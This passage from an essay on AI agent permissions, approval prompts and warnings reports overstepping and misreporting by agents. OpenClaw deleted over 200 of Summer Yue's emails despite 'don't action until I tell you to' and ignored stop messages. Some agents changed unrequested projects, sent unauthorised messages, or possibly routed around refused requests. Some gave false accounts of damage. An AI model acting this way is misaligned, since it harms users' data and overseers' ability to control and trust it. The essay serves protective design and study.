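If only 1 command in 2,000 is dangerous, the same calculation gives about 1%. A player who stops at every suspicious command will nearly always be right, but a programmer who does so at work will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. She will probably start to let suspicious commands through, even if she is just as good as the player at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. The game therefore gives a better idea of which threats are hard to recognize than of how many threats people would miss at work.

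Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the script's text appeared just above the prompt and included a line that sent data to an outside website. They missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code. Willison's imagined attack would exploit the same weakness, because the harm comes from what the command sets off.

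Alertness also led players to block safe commands, including one to clear out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

The game froze for a couple of seconds after a mistake, so players could learn from their errors. They improved over the first few commands, though they may only have been warming up. They missed more threats as time ran out. Players made about ten decisions per play on average, too few to show whether any learning would last.

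### What programmers say about their own attention

Besides surveying software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues carried out 18 interviews about how people supervise agents. They found that people understand an agent mainly through what they can see, such as its output and the changes it makes. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to do.

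Among those who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because these are self-reports and people don't necessarily notice their attention slipping. The participants were volunteers, so the study may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

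One interviewee was worried about permissions at first but then saw similar requests again and again. "So after that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Second-hand observation had an effect in that case, but the evidence is one person's own account.

After the same cautious interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or got around the refusals.

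Two other interviewees had seen an agent do more than they asked, and neither seems to have become consistently careful. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, but this person still reported trusting agents more as the tools improved. The other had seen an agent create extra files and still often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry, but did not allow changes to computer settings. These incidents were fairly mild, and the interviews do not show whether either person tightened any permissions afterwards.

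### More experience, fewer approvals

Anthropic's usage data show a similar drift on a larger scale. The Decoder reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, before automatic review existed, new users let Claude Code work without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The figure was more than 40% among people who had completed at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarizes the study.

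Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. The rate rose from 5% among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the increase may replace refusals at approval prompts, since users who get no prompts can stop an action only by interrupting. Anthropic also concedes that this kind of supervision works only if users are attentive and skilled enough to notice when an agent goes off course.

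As in the study by Mittal and colleagues, the experienced users did not include anyone who had quit after a disaster. The figures are consistent with a long run of good results making people bolder, as in Barron's experiments, but they can't show how people respond to a bad result.

### What users stop seeing

An approval prompt shows the user what her agent is trying to do, whether or not she approves it. Without prompts, she sees mainly the results. When automatic review blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so the user may never learn that it tried to take full control of an account when it only needed to arrange access to the bills. One of Salerno's interviewees found individual permission requests easy to understand but, after bypassing them, no longer knew what the agent was doing.

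People may quickly forget that they used to check an agent's actions. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. Wu recalled reading every prompt "extremely carefully" and often saying no. She credited better models for the change. Shihipar said, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow," and that it felt as if automatic review had always been there.

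Automatic review also makes harm rarer, so users have less to learn from. In the earlier example, an agent misuses its access in 1 task in 500, and a user needs about 346 tasks for an even chance of seeing it happen. If automatic review blocks 89% of the misuse and she doesn't see the blocks, she needs about 3,150 tasks, or 21 months at five a day. She may conclude that the agent itself is very safe. If she then turns off automatic review to save time, about nine times as much misuse will get through.

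Users lost less than it may seem when automatic review replaced approval prompts. Most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command shown on their screens, so they had learned nothing from the prompt. A quarter of sessions started with prompts off, and in those sessions automatic review would have added a check.

Showing users every blocked action would bring back some of what they no longer see, but many of the blocks may be false alarms. Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the review is "doing real work". But if automatic review wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁵). Nearly all of Gusto's blocks could therefore have been mistakes, and users notified of each one might soon stop reading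 the notices.

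## OpenClaw and what its users did about its risks

Anthropic sets Claude Code's defaults and can measure how people respond to them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, leaves more to its users, who install it on their own computers and give it instructions through a chat app. Its code and documentation are public, so we can follow how its warnings and defaults changed during the year. Its users have written a great deal about it online.

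### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it took its current name. By August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It works with many chat apps, including WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) notes that OpenClaw can also read and change files, run commands, control a web browser and install add-ons from a public marketplace.

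Some of this access is easy to overlook. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) explains that an agent using a browser already logged in to the user's accounts can get into those accounts. The agent doesn't have to go through a consent screen like the one Google shows before an app connects to Gmail. The developers recommend giving the agent a separate browser profile, which was the default.

In early 2026, OpenClaw's setup program opened with a security warning. The warning described the software as "a hobby project and still in beta" and included the line "If you're not comfortable with basic security and access control, don't run OpenClaw." To continue, users had to agree that OpenClaw was "powerful and inherently risky". The preselected answer was No, so pressing Enter without changing it exited the setup.

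Few companies would word an abstract warning so bluntly. It also appeared when users were first deciding what access to give, which is when Barron's experiments suggest that warnings help most. However, it didn't include the odds of harm or any specific loss.

The next screen offered a "QuickStart" option, which was also preselected. QuickStart accepted connections only from the user's own computer and required a secret token. This helped keep strangers out but did less to limit the agent itself. The warning recommended a sandbox and as few tools as possible, but new installations came with broad tools for programming and controlling the computer. The January documentation listed a personal agent with "full access, no sandbox" as a common arrangement. A user who read the warning and accepted every suggested setting could still give the agent more access than the warning advised.

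As a caution, the documentation also described an incident from the project's first day, when a tester asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder and the agent posted the whole list to a group chat. Readers who got that far had a second-hand account of what the agent had done, as well as a general warning.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is a director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Her job is to study how AI systems go wrong, so she probably understood the risks better than nearly any other user.

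She had tested OpenClaw on an inbox that held nothing important. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it performed well for weeks. She then connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger, and asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete," adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

The agent began deleting messages without waiting. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on 23 February. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. When she confronted it, the agent apologized and promised that it "won't happen again", according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but the promise did not limit what it could delete.

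According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the weeks of good results had been "gaining her trust", but those results were from a different task. By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did. A small inbox would not have caused this.

In the earlier example of an agent that misuses its access in 1 task in 500, every task carries the same risk, so each good result is weak evidence of safety. Yue's tests on a small inbox gave no evidence about whether the agent would fail on a very large one. Suppose she had thought there was a 10% chance that it would. An agent with this flaw handles a small inbox just as well as one without it, so the chance would still be 10% after 20 successful tests, or 2,000. She would have learned more from one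 trial on a large inbox full of copied messages.

Yue took precautions by testing the agent first and telling it to wait for her approval. But her instruction was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete. It didn't need that permission to suggest which emails to delete. Read-only access would have been enough, and it would have protected her inbox even if the agent had lost all her instructions.

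Stopping the agent was also harder than starting it. The January documentation told users to stop a misbehaving agent by closing the program that ran it, which is easy at the computer, but Yue was using her phone.

Expertise and general knowledge of the risks did not prevent Yue's mistake. Her story is weaker evidence about how direct observation affects the access users give agents afterwards. She wrote that "nothing humbles you" like such an experience, which describes a change in attitude, but we would need to know her later settings to tell whether she gave agents less access.

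### What the developers changed

OpenClaw's next release added phrases that the agent recognizes as commands to stop, including "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that". These resemble messages Yue reportedly sent, though the release notes do not mention her.

In early March, version 2026.3.2 went further. According to OpenClaw's release notes, new installations would start with a "messaging" set of tools, without the broad programming and system tools, unless the user chose otherwise. CoClaw (2026), an unofficial site, complained that the agent could still talk but no longer felt like "an operator with hands". Verified Skill, a third-party guide, reports that version 2026.3.7 gave new installations the wider "coding" set again, a change the developers labelled a "fix".

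Approval prompts changed in a similar way. By May, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw ran commands on the user's computer without prompts by default, which the developers call "YOLO" mode. Users could turn prompts on, but somebody had to be able to answer them. One user in the study by Ma and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, and the approval windows never appeared. Early in the year, OpenClaw by default blocked a command that needed approval if nobody could give it. In May, the default settings allowed such commands, but by July OpenClaw was blocking them by default again.

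OpenClaw's developers wanted fewer prompts because, according to their blog, prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them and users switch them off after a few minutes. *Safer Than YOLO* presents automatic review as an alternative. Commands on an approved list run at once, and a model examines the rest. The model can allow a low-risk command once, but it must pass anything doubtful to the user. Unlike Anthropic, the developers left automatic review optional. "We are not changing the default today," they wrote, because they did not want to take choice away from users.

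The warnings changed in both length and tone. The main security page grew from 12 kilobytes on 12 January to 44 on 22 February and 63 on 10 March. The additions offered careful users more help but also left everyone with more text to skip. In the setup program, OpenClaw replaced the statement that the software was "inherently risky" with one describing it as "personal-by-default" and saying that shared use "requires lock-down". Someone installing it only for their own use could reasonably conclude that the warning did not apply to them.

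In January, the developers wrote that there was no "perfectly secure" setup. By October, OpenClaw's *Security* page began with the statement that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who kept them were "in good shape". The defaults it describes mostly control who can contact the agent. For instance, a stranger who messages it usually receives a code and must wait for the owner's approval. These defaults would not have helped Yue, because she was giving the orders herself. In August, according to OpenClaw's introduction for new users, tools still ran directly on the owner's computer in the owner's main session unless the owner set up a sandbox.

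### What users wrote about access

Ma and colleagues studied what OpenClaw's users wrote on Reddit. They searched for the software's three names and gathered 1,100,308 posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. A language model picked out those in which people described using OpenClaw or trying to. In another round of coding, GPT-5 mini recorded what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent it concerned, whether the writer got what they wanted and what happened as a result. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described an outcome.

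The researchers checked the first step of the coding on 50 posts and found that the model had missed about a fifth of those it should have kept. In a check of 400 posts, GPT-5 mini's labels were at least 90% accurate on each question, but the researchers had used the same posts to develop their categories, so the labels may be less accurate for the rest.

One group of posts concerned what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Of the 2,425 posts in this group with a coded outcome, 719 (29.6%) were about exposure to risk. Ma and colleagues found that the users who wrote these 719 posts described access they had granted, usually at setup, rather than damage they had suffered. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Elsewhere in the group, a user had put OpenClaw on a rented server "to avoid it having access to my files", and another planned to process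 internal material only with models running on their own machine.

These posts are evidence that some people restrict an agent's access without first seeing an agent misuse it. The user with the rented server gave a reason that didn't depend on any incident. But we don't know what first made these people cautious. The posts cover the weeks before and after Yue's story, so some writers may have been responding to her experience rather than to an abstract warning.

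The finding that users described "access, not damage" also rests on only 20 excerpts, which one researcher read as a random sample of the 719 in the category. The category included both harm that people reported and harm they clearly expected, and the sample was meant to tell these apart. Even if none of the 20 described actual damage, up to about 14% of the category, or 100 posts, could plausibly describe it.

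Other users were giving OpenClaw more access. One was getting it a phone number and a debit card. Another asked how to stop a Mac mini from requesting permission for things they had already told the agent to do. Autonomy, meaning what the agent let people achieve, was the main concern in 14,554 posts, about twice as many as in the entire group of posts about access.

Failures did not always lead users to tighten permissions either. When OpenClaw proved unreliable, users tended to switch its model, move it to another machine or give it easier tasks. Most of these failures were unfinished tasks, so cutting off access would not have helped. The experienced users in the study by Mittal and colleagues also tended to choose remedies other than tightening permissions.

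The users who seemed happiest with how they supervised their agents had often made one firm decision in advance. One user's rule for outgoing messages was that "nothing sends without a human". With a rule like this, the user has only one kind of action to check.

### Reported problems and recommended protections

A second study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) by Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, focused on security. The researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models selected 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. The researchers added 180 problem reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page.

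The researchers identified 521 weaknesses in these reports. The largest category was poor access control (184, or 35%), which ranged from weak logins to agents acting beyond their permissions. Another 96 (18%) involved exposed information, and 87 (17%) involved prompt injection and similar flaws. One user wrote that after they connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Many other reports described a danger but no actual harm, and the researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness.

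The study counts 543 suggestions, from 315 comments, that people gave one another about protections. It does not show which protections they adopted.

| Advice | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can access | 27% |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% |
| Monitor and record what it does | 14% |
| Be careful with add-ons | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
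| Require human approval | 10% |
| Keep it off the public internet | 10% |

Limits on access, isolation, protected passwords and restricted networks make up 64% of the suggestions. Willison prefers this general approach. One commenter advised giving the agent its own GitHub key that could only propose code changes.

A few commenters described their own habits. One wrote, "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes." If that request is only an instruction to the agent, it is the same protection that failed for Yue.

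### Did publicity change anyone's settings?

Yue's story reached a large audience, and Fortune calls her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. One reader responded, "I'll stick to my supervised use of AI for now." This reader stated only an intention and seems to have been cautious already.

Neither study of users' posts measured how much access people gave OpenClaw before and after 23 February, so neither can show whether the publicity changed behaviour. Ma and colleagues report their results for the whole period together. Splitting the posts they studied at that date could show whether people began to talk more about access, but not whether they changed how much they gave.

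Counts of exposed installations don't answer the question either. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* reports that 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were open to the internet in early 2026. A single count cannot show a change. This one also concerns whether outsiders could reach the agent, while Yue's problem was what the agent could do to its owner's email. A user who heeded her story might remove the agent's ability to delete and leave its internet connection unchanged.

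We therefore have no before-and-after evidence that publicity changed people's settings. Even if researchers had surveyed settings in February and March, the results would have been hard to interpret. Soon after Yue's post, new installations started with fewer tools, whether or not their owners had heard of her. Official warnings and news of other security problems also appeared in those months. Zheng and colleagues mention an alert from China's national cybersecurity response team and a March investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed online. A fair test would compare people who had installed the same version, some of whom had heard about Yue and some of whom had not, on the permissions they had chosen themselves.

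### Who writes about security on forums

People post about an agent's permissions only if they know that the permissions exist and matter. Zheng and colleagues argue that users without technical training may not recognize a risk, may not know what to do about it, and may be unable to carry out the fix even when somebody explains it.

Worried people probably also post more often. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are alarmed about access, and that 20% of them write one post each about it, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The alarmed users, who are 10% of all users, would then write 200 of the 290 posts, or 69%. Some people also post repeatedly, and Ma and colleagues could not tell which posts came from the same person.

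Confident posts can be misleading. One user warned that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone on the internet take full control of it. QuickStart accepted connections only from the user's own computer, but versions packaged to run in containers (isolated environments) accept outside connections by default, according to the October documentation. The warning may have been accurate for that user's installation but not for most readers'.

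The forums also leave out people who read the setup warning, accepted the preselected No and never used OpenClaw. An abstract warning was enough to stop them, and nobody knows how many there were.

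## Onboarding, default permissions and safety messages

OpenClaw's developers chose what new users read first, which answer was preselected and which tools the agent started with. Every company that offers an agent makes similar decisions, which affect all its users, including those who never open the settings.

### How Dots and Muse introduce access

Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and its user can connect it to more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). When the user is away, it looks through those apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot found that a man had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need the user's approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *How we build safety,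 security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot can do on its own and can add "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before it acts.

Meta describes similar protections for Muse. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying that a separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending email or buying something, keeps a record of what it did, and lets users choose how much access each app gets. Techlicious reports that, according to Meta, users can review and withdraw that access at any time.

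Users still need to know which actions count as sensitive. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian story in which Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house. Someone who knows that Muse asks before sending email may not have thought about what Muse tells a buyer.

Both companies tell users more about benefits and safeguards than about particular harms. OpenAI's safety page for Dots has headings such as "Secure sign-ins" and "Clear rules for taking action". Its December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, opens with a dot that catches a rise in an internet bill and another that notices a $300 price cut on a TV its user has already bought. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more specific about the risks, telling reporters that agents could "leak sensitive medical information, or even deplete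 bank accounts", according to Fast Company Middle East.

Some providers let ChatGPT users add related services while connecting an account, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises checking each service. OpenAI says users can also choose their permission settings before connecting any apps, so a cautious user can start with strict rules.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, published from 2024 to 2026, for letting users set an agent's permissions. They looked for systems that require little work from users, define rules precisely and enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 did all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

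The five commercial agents tested in May and June were better at letting users change their minds, but they mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and relying on a model's judgement, which they could not inspect. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. Agent mode, which used a remote browser, had no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode and added more settings to the chat mode, so a user's knowledge of these controls can go out of date within months.

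### Why defaults matter

Suppose 1,000 people connect an assistant to their email, and 10% of them change its permission to delete messages. If deletion is on by default, 100 people turn it off and 900 remain exposed. A warning that doubled the share who act would protect another 100. If deletion is off by default and 10% turn it on, 100 people are exposed, so turning it off by default would protect 800 more people than leaving it on.

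The two shares would not be equal in practice, because only the narrow default gets in people's way. But even if half of users turned deletion on, the narrow default would protect 400 more people than the wide one, four times as many as the warning would.

This argument is stronger than the direct evidence for it, because none of the studies described so far randomly gave agent users different default permissions and tracked what they did. Developers do often ask for too much, since most of the Google Drive apps that Harkous and colleagues reviewed requested access they did not need. But users also reject some narrow defaults. OpenClaw's developers restored a wider set of tools soon after restricting it, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with all prompts off.

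Security engineers have long used two principles to choose defaults. Under "least privilege", a program gets only the access its job requires. A system that "fails closed" refuses an action when nobody has decided whether to allow it. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its business agents. According to its *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need human approval by default, though the agent's builder can change this.

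Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, also limits what agents can read by default. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* explains that a new agent has no general access to a workspace. Its creator picks particular pages and decides whether the agent can view, comment on or edit them. To give the agent access to every page, the creator has to turn on that setting and accept a warning. Only people about to grant this access see the warning, so others don't grow tired of it.

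An agent that starts with little access has to ask for more, and Yan's participants approved about two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw under "ask" rules. Starting with little access therefore works best if each request covers one task and the access expires when the task ends, so that approving a bad request doesn't give the agent lasting access.

### Making changes reversible

Some actions need no approval in advance if the user can undo them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had any effect.

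In the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, agents overwrote files (44%), deleted them (39%) or leaked secrets such as passwords (17%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

People are more likely to report a permanent loss than a file they quickly restored, so permanent losses are probably less common in everyday use than in these reports. The reports also overstate how often users notice a problem, because users who never noticed one could not have reported it. The user noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, and the few cases with an unaware victim came from security researchers.

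Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, software that sits between an agent and the computer's files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees its own changes and can go on working. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself.

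YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can undo one step without losing everything else. Undoing a change doesn't protect secrets the agent has already read, so YoloFS pauses the agent when it tries to open a file in a protected place and asks the user whether to allow it. Her answer can become a rule for that file or its whole folder. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

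The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a program for tidying code that also deleted documentation. Claude Code by itself let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in the other. When it ran with YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and mistook it for normal behaviour in three. In one of these, a script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, and the agent assumed this was intended. The changes in all three tasks were still waiting for the user's decision, so nothing had yet been lost.

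They also ran 112 ordinary file tasks to see how often each agent interrupted its user.

| Coding agent | Tasks completed correctly | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission prompts without reducing its success. Codex did as well by keeping commands inside a sandbox and asking for permission only when a command had to run outside it.

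These tests used a program in place of human users. It chose "allow" whenever it could, so we don't know whether users would have rejected the damage in the three tasks where the agent accepted it. The number of prompts also excludes the final review. The projects in the damage test had at most 41 lines of code. After a long session on a real project, a user might face hundreds of changed files and accept them all unread. The review would still let her see what had happened to her files, rather than having to guess from a command.

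### Three ways to introduce an agent

In a trial run, a new assistant works on the user's real mailbox but only lists what it would do, so she might learn that it would archive her invoices before it has archived any. The best support for trial runs comes from studies of phone and Google Drive apps, in which people became more selective when they saw examples from their own data. Some support also comes from Shome and colleagues, who watched 31 people use agents for the first time. The participants worked out what an agent could do from its results, not from anything shown on screen beforehand. Yan's participants had to write their rules without seeing any results, and mostly chose "ask".

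A trial run is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If an agent misuses its access in 1 task in 500, a trial of 20 tasks has only about a 4% chance (1 − 0.998²⁰) of including a case. The trial should also use the whole mailbox, because Summer Yue's small test inbox could not reveal the problem that a large one caused. The agent has to read the mail to make its list, so the trial protects the user from unwanted changes but not from the agent reading something private. To test the idea, a company could randomly assign new users to a trial run or the ordinary setup, then compare the two groups' permissions on the first day and three months later.

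After setup, users could see a record of what the agent has accessed. Showing people how phone apps used their data led them to change permissions, at least for a week or so. But the novices in the study by Shome and colleagues found agents' logs hard to follow because the important steps were buried in long, uniform text. A useful record might show that the assistant read 12 messages from the accountant and opened two files in the tax folder, then list separately anything that seems unrelated to the task.

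The company's software, rather than the agent, should write this record. Among the cases Zhong and colleagues studied where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

The record also needs a control beside each entry. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser add-on that highlights private information on a page an agent is using. Fourteen people tried three versions: one with highlighting and a way to block the agent, one with highlighting alone, and one with neither. They were more frustrated when they could only see what the agent was using than when they could also block it.

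The researchers conclude from interviews that awareness without control is worse than no awareness at all. One participant said of the highlighting alone, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." The ratings don't establish this conclusion, because frustration did not differ significantly between the version with highlighting alone and the version with neither highlighting nor control. The interviews are a small basis for a general rule, but a company loses little by putting an "off" switch next to each line of the record. It could test the effect of the record itself by giving all users the switches and showing only half of them what the agent had done.

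The third option is a safe simulated attack. The evidence for it is limited but direct. In the industrial control experiment, practice with failures helped students catch the first real one. The phishing trials are the main reason to doubt this approach, but they tested whether people stayed alert to later emails, whereas a simulation for agent users could teach them to change a permission. For example, the assistant in a practice mailbox could read a malicious email and forward a fake tax return to a stranger. The user would then turn off the assistant's permission to send email without approval, run the same attack again and see it fail.

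Nobody has tested whether this changes permissions on people's real accounts. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a written warning, a true story about someone else or the practice mailbox, then check their settings after a month. This would also test the popular view directly, which the HAT-Lab experiment could not do.

### Writing a better warning

The warning "Agents can make mistakes" applies to every agent under every setting, so it gives users no reason to choose one setting over another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more candid when the company launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. He said he would not yet use it "for high-stakes uses or with a lot of personal information", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent*. Users would still have to judge how much personal information is too much, for example whether they could share one tax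 return.

A more useful warning names the action, the data, the worst likely result and whether the user can undo it. Altman's advice, rewritten for the screen where a user decides how the assistant may send email, could read:

> Let the assistant send email without asking you? It could send any file it can open, including your tax returns, to the wrong person, and you can't take back a sent email. A criminal could use your Social Security number to borrow money in your name.

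The button that keeps approval on would be the prominent one. Later, when the assistant is about to send something unusual, the message can be shorter and more exact:

> Send "Tax return 2025" to R. Harris? You have never written to this address. Your accountant, Rachel Harris, uses a different one. You can't undo this.

Prompts that leave out these details cause trouble. Zhong and colleagues identified 31 reports in which an approval prompt told the user too little. A typical prompt might ask the user to approve a command that runs a setup script but not show what the script does. Participants in the PrivWeb study ignored notices full of code or web addresses but valued plain labels, such as one identifying a university transcript. The short notices about particular emails in Lain's first phishing trial are further evidence that specific messages can work.

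Better wording may achieve little without a better layout. Chrome's new certificate warning named the information at risk, but it had little effect until Google also made the safe button more prominent. To find out which parts of an agent's message matter, researchers could remove one part at a time and compare how many harmful and harmless actions people approve. Harmful requests would have to be as rare in the test as they are in real use.

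The last sentence of each example may be the most useful, because it tells people when they can relax. Before the assistant moves newsletters to the trash, the company can tell users that the newsletters will stay there for 30 days, or it can skip the message.

### An email assistant over three months

The assistant that sends a tax return to an accountant is an example of how these pieces could work together. This is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

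| Stage | What the assistant can do alone | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Read email and the calendar, write drafts | Opening files, sending anything |
| The accountant's task | Open last year's tax return, until the task ends | Sending it |
| After two weeks | Send messages without attachments to people the user often writes to | Sending attachments, writing to anyone new |
| Third month | Also move promotional email to the trash | The same as before |

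On the first day, the user connects her email and sees a trial run of the assistant on the past month's messages. She notices that it would have accepted two invitations she meant to decline, so she leaves the permission for sending set to "ask". The company chose a Gmail scope that lets the assistant move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently.

When a user asks the assistant to send her tax return to her accountant, Harris, it requests access to that one file, for this task only. Before sending, it shows her the recipient's address beside the one Harris normally uses. If she approves, the message waits in an outbox for ten minutes, which gives her a second chance to notice that it is addressed to a different Harris.

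After two weeks, the assistant offers to email the user's frequent contacts without asking for approval each time. The company's software has to enforce the limit to frequent contacts, because Google's permission to send mail covers every recipient. Each Friday, the user gets a short record of what the assistant opened and sent, with a switch beside each kind of access.

If a user's assistant does five tasks a day with 12 actions each, asking about every action would produce 5,400 prompts in 90 days. If it instead asks before sending each email for the first two weeks, and sends two a day, she approves 28. After that, it asks only about emails with an attachment or a new recipient. If those are one in ten, she sees about 15 more prompts over the remaining 76 days. Even with occasional requests to open files, she has few enough prompts to read each one.

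By the third month, she has given the assistant about 450 tasks. If it misuses its access in 1 task in 500, there is a 41% chance (0.998⁴⁵⁰) that it has not yet done so. A clean record is therefore a poor reason to remove the remaining prompts, but a better one to let the assistant tidy promotional email, because she can recover deleted messages from the trash. Access that she has not used for a month expires automatically.

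If something goes wrong, the user needs to be able to stop everything from her phone, which Yue could not do. Some of the novices Shome and colleagues watched asked for the same thing, including one who wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". After the user stops the assistant, its app could show her the one permission setting that would have prevented the problem, while she still remembers why it matters.

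Under this design, if two of her frequent contacts share a surname, the assistant can send a private message to the wrong one without a prompt, and she has only the ten minutes it spends in the outbox to catch the mistake. Preventing this would require a prompt for every email, and she would probably soon stop reading the prompts.

### Objections

A user buys an agent to save time, and every restriction reduces the time saved. One PrivWeb participant said that if he had to supervise the agent constantly, "I might as well do it myself." The agent can make reversible changes without a prompt, which addresses much of this complaint. That doesn't help when an agent working overnight finds a bargain that ends before its user wakes up. The user might reasonably let it spend up to $50 without asking and accept that it will sometimes waste the money.

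Protections can also make people feel safer than they are. The model that PrivWeb used to find private information was right about 75% of the time, and participants seldom corrected what it missed. An "undo" button could also mislead people, since it can't reverse a leak. Companies can reduce this danger by saying what a protection doesn't cover, but some HAT-Lab participants took an alert as a sign of quality, which suggests that some users will be reassured anyway.

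Vivid warnings may drive people away from a tool that would have helped them. In Harbach's experiments, people who saw what an app could access often declined both apps on offer instead of choosing the one that required less access. A message that offers only "allow" or "cancel" encourages that response. Adding a "just this file" option lets a worried user limit access and still use the tool. Companies should judge a warning by how much useful work still gets done as well as by how much overreach it prevents.

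Simulated attacks can deceive users. If a company secretly staged a leak in a user's real mailbox, it would frighten her and give her good reason to distrust its next alert, which she might dismiss as another drill. The company can avoid both problems by asking permission first and using a practice mailbox. This makes the exercise somewhat less realistic, because people who expect an attack look harder for one, as Wauters's players did. That matters little when the exercise is about changing a permission, since it teaches the user what the setting does rather than testing how alert she is.

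The most serious objection to these measures is that they leave users to fix problems companies created. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* calls on the industry to design for security and privacy from the start and to give users adequate controls. The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues support putting design first. The researchers judged that the agent's software contributed to 218 of the 290 cases, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105, with many cases counted more than once. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer.
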